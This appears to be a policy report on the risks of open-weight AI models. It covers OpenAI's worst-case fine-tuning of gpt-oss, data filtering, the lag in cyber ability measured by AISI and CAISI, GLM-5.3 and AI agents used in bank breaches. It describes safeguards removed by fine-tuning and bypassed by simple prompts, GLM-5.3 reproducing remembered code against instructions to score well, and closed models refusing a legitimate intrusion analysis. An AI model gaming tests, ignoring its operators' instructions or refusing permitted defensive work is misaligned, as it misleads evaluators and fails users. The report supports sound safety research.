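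*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and attribute it to fear of losing technological dominance. They also warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The criticism of the chairmen's motives doesn't rebut CAISI's or CrowdStrike's results, because those motives don't affect whether the results are correct. The warning about costs is probably right for companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which chose Chinese models partly because they were cheaper.

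## Testing before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Developers can't correct a mistake after they publish a model's weights, so they have to consider beforehand what other people might turn the model into. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to turn the larger one into a tool for biological and cyber attacks and measured how far they got.

### Control before and after release

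In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not have taken back from the people who had downloaded it.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, though some oversight is still possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that hosting companies know which models their customers use, so a developer could ask them to watch for abuse. Hosting companies can't monitor copies on private machines, however.

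Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable the safeguards trained into them, such as refusing dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

A model's refusal rate for dangerous requests on release day is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses. Its capabilities once someone has removed the refusals are a better guide.

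### Marginal risk

Even a model that can do harm may add little to what people could do already. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a release. One of their examples is sexual images of real people made without consent:

| Step | Application to sexual images |
|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attackers | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
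| Describe the existing risk | People have long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images of women |
| Describe the existing defences | Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| Show what open models add | Users can adapt a model to one particular person, after which non-experts can easily make more images |
| Ask how easily society could defend itself | The models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible; action against specially adapted versions and the images themselves is |
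| State the uncertainties | Safeguards on future models do nothing about those already released, and images can spread through encrypted or anonymous channels |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, citing real incidents. They reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That second conclusion, from February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

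They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether that information is already online. A developer can't decide whether to publish a model from this method alone, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the added risk or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

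### The worst-case study

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy defines High capability in biology as giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The second question, about marginal risk, is whether publishing the larger model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

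Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release. The researchers took the role of an attacker who had expert staff, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking-competition puzzles. OpenAI did not publish either version.

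The biology tests compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The tests used a version of o3 trained not to refuse.

| Test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
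| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in 52 unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The modified gpt-oss beat the estimated expert score of about 20 per cent on the long-answer test. But it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

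The cyber training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error and the modified model still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses in every new model, so the reassuring cyber result applies to gpt-oss and not to later models of similar size.

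OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

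### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also wrote the definition of High, chose most of the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant. But few outside testers could match its training methods or computing budget, and it published enough detail for others to criticise the study.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get further than they did. Their training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, and their software for running the model was simple. They also didn't try training the model on the biology text that OpenAI had removed from its original training data. Attackers will also have better tools in later years and can use them on the same weights.

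The choice of o3 as the yardstick also matters because OpenAI had already released a stronger closed system, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. A score below o3 therefore put gpt-oss below the threshold that OpenAI thought its own products might just have reached. An open model as capable as o3 could still be more dangerous, because OpenAI controls who uses o3.

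An outside tester can catch things the developer has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes about three weeks of tests on a closed OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. The same fix would do much less good in an open-weight model, because users could undo it. Outside testers of an open-weight model would need the power to delay or stop its release if they found a dangerous ability. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI gave nobody outside the company that power.

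### A comparison that moves

How much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do depends on which versions are compared. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the biology tests. The statement that other open models scored at or near gpt-oss's level refers to the unmodified version without a browser. Ideally, OpenAI would have given the rival models the same hostile training, but it said it lacked the capacity. The rivals' worst-case abilities were therefore probably higher than their scores, so the comparison with the modified model erred on the side of caution by overstating what gpt-oss added.

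A more serious problem appears when many developers reason in this way. Let *c*ₖ be the capability of the *k*th model to be published and *m*ₖ₋₁ the highest capability among those already public. The release adds

max(0, *c*ₖ − *m*ₖ₋₁).

Suppose the best public model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, serious danger begins at 60, and each new model scores 3 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully report that it added only 3 points, but the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

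The baseline has already risen a long way. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo in December 2026, it compared the model with several others on DeepSWE, a programming test. The open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). Programming scores don't measure danger, and GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on a test of scientific work. But a developer checking today whether its model adds much to what is public will compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro rather than R1, so a far more capable model than gpt-oss can pass.

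Marginal risk still matters when a developer is deciding whether to release a particular model. If thousands of people already have an equally capable model, withholding another one protects hardly anyone and deprives its would-be users of the benefits. The total risk from all releases matters more to governments, or to developers acting together, because they can influence the whole series.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

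Testing can only measure how dangerous a model is. The main technical alternative to withholding a dangerous model is to train one that never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with several models of 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biological topics that could help an attacker. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens.

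The filter had two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of words and kept the 92 per cent that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model, trained on documents that experts had labelled, then classified the rest as safe to keep or not. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in the last. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

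The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. On questions about biological threats that they had to answer without a list of choices, they did no better than chance. (The questions cover harmless knowledge related to such threats, and the models were too weak to be useful to an attacker anyway.)

Filtering also made the models much harder to modify. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. This may be because later safeguards mostly hide knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

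Reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs less than the number of steps suggests. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate the computing cost at under $100, provided that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is getting the text. The collection they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

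Filtering has a second weakness, which an attacker can exploit without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they gave a filtered model the relevant summary, it answered well, because it could still read and reason. A model connected to a search engine could use dangerous information in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document with a search engine can also read it without a model. That is less reassuring when the task requires combining many documents, which newer models do well. One of the safeguards they added after training prevented the filtered models from using the summaries, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

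Filtering out only part of the biology data used to train a model may not make it worse at biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected.

### Safeguards that survive modification

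Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has over 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model they tried.

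In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second safeguard to filtering. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that had been filtered out. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone, and general ability hardly suffered. For the smallest models, the second safeguard only tripled the amount needed.

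The twentyfold improvement starts from a very low base. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. An attacker could undo its safeguard with about 2 million tokens, or 0.01 per cent as much text. Undoing the safeguard in a large model would take more text, but developers would have to test that at full scale. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some newer proposals remain untested on the largest models.

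Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that biologists use to study proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of such proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights. But fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for $47 to $79 of computing time. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

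### Later tests by other developers

Casper and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about the safety of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile modification, and none described a staged release or training meant to make safeguards harder to remove. The developers may have done more than they published. The survey stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest open models of 2026.

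The closest later counterpart to OpenAI's study comes from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American start-up, which published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company previewed a smaller version at the same time but held back its weights until after testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's own safety tests and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release for dangers including biological weapons, cyber-attacks and sabotage by the model itself.

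Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for its fine-tuning study and similarly concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores alone can miss. But it gave no scores, so readers can't check the conclusion as they can with gpt-oss. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.3 in stages, with government tests of its cyber abilities.

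The principle is well on its way to becoming a norm among safety researchers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) gives researchers a common set of tests for modified models, which should make this work cheaper and its results easier to compare. There is too little evidence to call the principle a norm among developers. They have little commercial reason to adopt it, because thorough testing costs money and may delay a release, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model.

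## Cyber-attack ability that anyone can download: GLM-5.3

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the modified gpt-oss could not break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Within a year, an open-weight model had taken over a simulated company network by itself. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched the first closed model known for building sophisticated attacks on its own. Closed models still lead, which gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them.

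### How testers measure the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the capability lag in cybersecurity by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. The shorter of its two kinds of test consists of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience in security. A model gets five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

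The longer tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses that a model must find and exploit in sequence. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step path from first access to full control. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI records how many steps it completes.

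AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

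AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't get past a particular defence or because it lost track of a long plan. Both estimates describe only past progress. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and no open model had matched them by July. The time GLM-5.2 took to reach February's level is a weak guide to how long the next open model would take to reach April's.

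In October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations' methods differ, so the lag may not have grown.

CAISI, the American government's testing body, combines results from many tests into a single score with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have sat different exams. In its simplest form, if a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, the model's chance of solving the task is

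*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task 20 per cent of the time has odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). With 400 more points, its odds are 2.5, and it solves the task 71 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's four-month figure.

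The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length range run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The benefit is limited because V4-Pro got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but not when a step is beyond its ability.

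### Kimi K3's unfinished exploits

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the next strong open model. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, starting with crashing the program. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

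The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 per cent for K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But K3 didn't reach the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models reached it on 20 on average. A method that only crashes the browser is far less useful to an attacker than one that takes over the computer, so K3's score makes it look more dangerous than it was.

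K3 did better on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

If K3's true success rate is 10 per cent and its runs are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, and the result is compatible with any rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. A real company might also notice the failed attempts. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers built in. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody directed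 it to and gave it initial access.

### The two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

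Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so Z.ai evidently wanted at least some of the cyber ability that it then delayed releasing. In the title of its announcement, however, Z.ai called the model's cyber abilities "emergent", a word researchers use for skills that appear without anyone aiming for them.

Z.ai said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies, and users can undo it. The delay therefore did little to make the published model safer. It mainly let the security partners use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws before attackers had the model.

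Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The model has 320 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, about a tenth the size of K3's download. They fit on seven graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, though running the model also takes working memory. Equipment costs would keep many people from running K3 privately, but they are a much smaller obstacle for a criminal group that wants to run GLM-5.3.

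### How capable GLM-5.3 is

A CAISI assessment published on 17 September described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In April, Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

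These rates are 12.2 and 13.7 per cent. If all the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference of 1.5 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 2.3 points. By this measure, the open model had caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months. It was also a big step up from K3, which hadn't produced a full exploit in July, though the two results come from different testers.

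Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it gains if customers or governments come to see open weights as dangerous. This conflict of interest matters most for its findings on safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards but never worked against the protected versions of Claude. Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences well, so the comparison may overstate Claude's advantage. It is easier to believe that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, because CAISI had already found something similar in GLM-5.2, which refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused to build an exploit in ten trials where no such purpose was stated.

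Irregular, a security company, separately tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it got into one application, used it to reach internal systems, coordinated its work across several machines and extracted the target data. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open model. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Open models' lag behind closed ones therefore looks longer on multistage attacks than on browser exploits, as it did for GLM-5.2.

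Irregular also found evidence that some of the highest scores may overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find real flaws. In a different test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code reconstructed from memory helped the model in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Memory helps much less with a real undiscovered flaw, because the remembered version contains it too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular forbade this.

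This finding may be relevant to GLM-5.3's most widely reported score, 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities that are already known, so some of the programs, and perhaps the fixes, may have been in the models' training data. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The exploits and the completed scenarios are better evidence of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3.

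### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines. It rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Alongside the model, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

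The count of 2,436 comes from Z.ai, and a list of possible flaws protects nobody until someone checks and repairs them. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post by the Italian company noze, cites a result from the paper that introduced CyberGym. AI models produced 759 crashes, which people sorted by hand to find nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or one for every 84 crashes. If a programmer needs two hours to examine each crash, finding one confirmed vulnerability takes 169 hours, or about a month of work. Z.ai has probably done some of this sorting already, since it gave severity ratings, but the maintainers of the 269 projects still have to write and test the repairs, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

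Closed models help defenders too. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with partners through Project Glasswing, which enabled them to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, over four times Z.ai's count. The partners also had months before a comparable model was public. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a small software company or hospital IT department it left out can use GLM-5.3 without needing permission.

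When Hugging Face needed to analyse an intrusion, closed models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, so their questions can look much like an attacker's. A safeguard based only on the text of a request will sometimes block both. Running an open model in-house also keeps stolen passwords and customer records out of another company's logs.

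The developer of a closed model could solve much of this problem by verifying its customers and relaxing the safeguards for security teams. But verification takes time, and a company that has just discovered an intruder needs help at once. GLM-5.2 gave Hugging Face a usable model immediately, when it would otherwise have had to wait for permission or do the analysis without one. GLM-5.2 probably does this work and builds exploits for the same reason, which is that its safeguards react mainly to openly stated bad intentions.

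### The South Korean bank breaches

The best-documented attacks involving GLM-5.3 so far came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. By 6 October, intruders had reportedly exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

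Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese program that directs AI agents to scan a target for weaknesses and plan how to get in. Companies use such tools for penetration testing, in which they hire someone to break into their own systems. ARTEX connects to a language model that the user chooses and has none built in.

On 7 October the American security company CrowdStrike published an analysis of the attacker's infrastructure, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders containing settings and records of AI sessions open to the internet. According to CrowdStrike, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for additional sessions in Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's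 programming tool, but it can work with other companies' models, so its presence doesn't show that a Claude model took part. Bot Mutiny, which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer, notes that the report doesn't identify the model behind the attacker's other Claude sessions.

GLM-5.3 therefore played a supporting role at most. It is unclear from the published accounts which steps it carried out, or whether any bank would have stayed safe without it. The day before CrowdStrike's report, and more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert wrote that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike's findings mean his statement needs qualifying, but they don't disprove it.

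They are more troubling for open-weight models in general, since the main model was open-weight. It was DeepSeek's cheap, fast version rather than the strongest open model for cyber-attack. Like many ordinary OpenRouter customers, the attacker apparently needed a model that was good enough and inexpensive to run for long periods.

The attacker may not have needed published weights. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which may have passed requests on to DeepSeek's own service. In that case, the attacker could have done the same with a closed model. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, which is closed. The services this attacker seems to have relied on could have closed the account, but they didn't prevent the breaches.

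Police had not identified the attacker by 8 October and were still examining whether one person or a group was responsible (Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease, but this case doesn't establish that because the attacker's skill is unknown. Leaving one's own records open to the internet is an amateurish mistake, but skilled hackers have made it too.

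A larger campaign followed within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group had used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organisations. In the 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The group carried out extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. Neither CrowdStrike nor BleepingComputer cited confirmation from a government or a victim. The campaign suggests that agents let attackers work on many targets at once. The reports again name DeepSeek rather than GLM-5.3.

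### The defender's window

How much of the capability lag defenders have left after dealing with a flaw depends on how quickly they work:

window = lag − (time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix).

Suppose the lag is 150 days, and defenders need 30 days to find a flaw using a closed model, 45 to write and test a patch, and 60 to install it. They finish 15 days before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaw. If the lag is 120 days, attackers get the model 15 days before defenders finish.

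In practice, people install a patch at different times. Suppose it is ready after 75 days, as in the example, and that every 30 days half of the machines still without it receive it. If the lag is *L* days, the share of machines still exposed when the open model arrives is 2^(−(*L* − 75)/30). With months of 30 days, this gives:

| Capability lag | Time left for installing the patch | Machines still exposed |
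|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 225 days | 0.6% |
| 7 months | 135 days | 4% |
| 6 months | 105 days | 9% |
| 4 months | 45 days | 35% |

The patching speeds are invented, but at any steady rate of installation each lost month multiplies the number of exposed machines, in this case by two. The fall in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 months therefore matters more than it may seem. A short delay before release helps for the same reason. If defenders already have a patch, two extra weeks reduce the number of exposed machines by 28 per cent. But if they are still looking for the flaw, as Z.ai's partners presumably were in August, two weeks may not be enough to protect anyone.

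The calculation assumes that defenders start work as soon as the closed model appears, which was true of Glasswing's partners but not of most organisations. It also works better for old flaws than for new ones. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a flaw when given both the patch and the vulnerable program. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, an attacker can start building an exploit on the day a company publishes a patch. No capability lag remains to protect users from attacks on these flaws, so they are exposed until they install the fix. Defenders keep an advantage with flaws that only the newest closed models can find, if they keep the patch secret until it is ready and then install it quickly.

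Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model with Mythos-level abilities on a desktop computer. It calls the attempt to keep such models from criminals unwinnable and recommends stronger security in government and business instead. The advice on security is sound whatever happens to open models, and the Korean breaches show how much remains to be done. But delaying attackers' access is still worthwhile if defenders can patch many more machines in an extra month, even though attackers get the model in the end.

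### Biological risk

These results are little evidence of how close open models are to helping with a biological attack. AISI warns that its cyber tests support no inferences about other abilities, and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 show that a single model's lag behind closed models varies from one field to another. The model's cyber ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, four months earlier, but its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

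Cyber ability probably spreads faster than biological ability. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so developers can train a model on thousands of practice attacks, as Z.ai did. Checking a laboratory procedure takes days or weeks and requires materials and practical skill, which an attacker would also need. Developers can also remove some dangerous biology from the training data without harming a model's other abilities much. Doing the same for hacking would be hard because hacking draws on the programming skills that customers pay for.

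CAISI's results on safeguards are more directly relevant. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much help the model could give.

The reasoning behind the defender's window also applies to biology, but defenders there need much more time. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the fix to millions of machines over the internet. Developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and giving it to a whole population usually takes years. A lag of four to seven months, or even twice that, would not be long enough.

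## Banning, licensing or subsidising: the American policy dispute of 2026

If defenders need more time than the capability lag gives them, they have a reason to ask governments to slow the spread of weights. In July 2026 American officials considered restricting Chinese models, although they talked more about stolen technology than about cyber-attacks. Most of the American AI industry took sides, and several rival proposals followed, few of which would affect the copies people already have.

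### From Kimi K3 to the House report

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering restrictions on Chinese models. A Chinese-language retelling, 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026), lists measures that officials had discussed in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office had considered public warnings. The White House had considered an executive order that would let American companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. Commerce had also circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains, but officials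 who feared they would harm innovation blocked them.

K3's performance revived these ideas. By then Sriram Krishnan, an adviser who favoured free markets, had left the White House. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials preferred a mix of regulatory pressure, purchasing limits and security warnings to an outright ban.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale. A White House official also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

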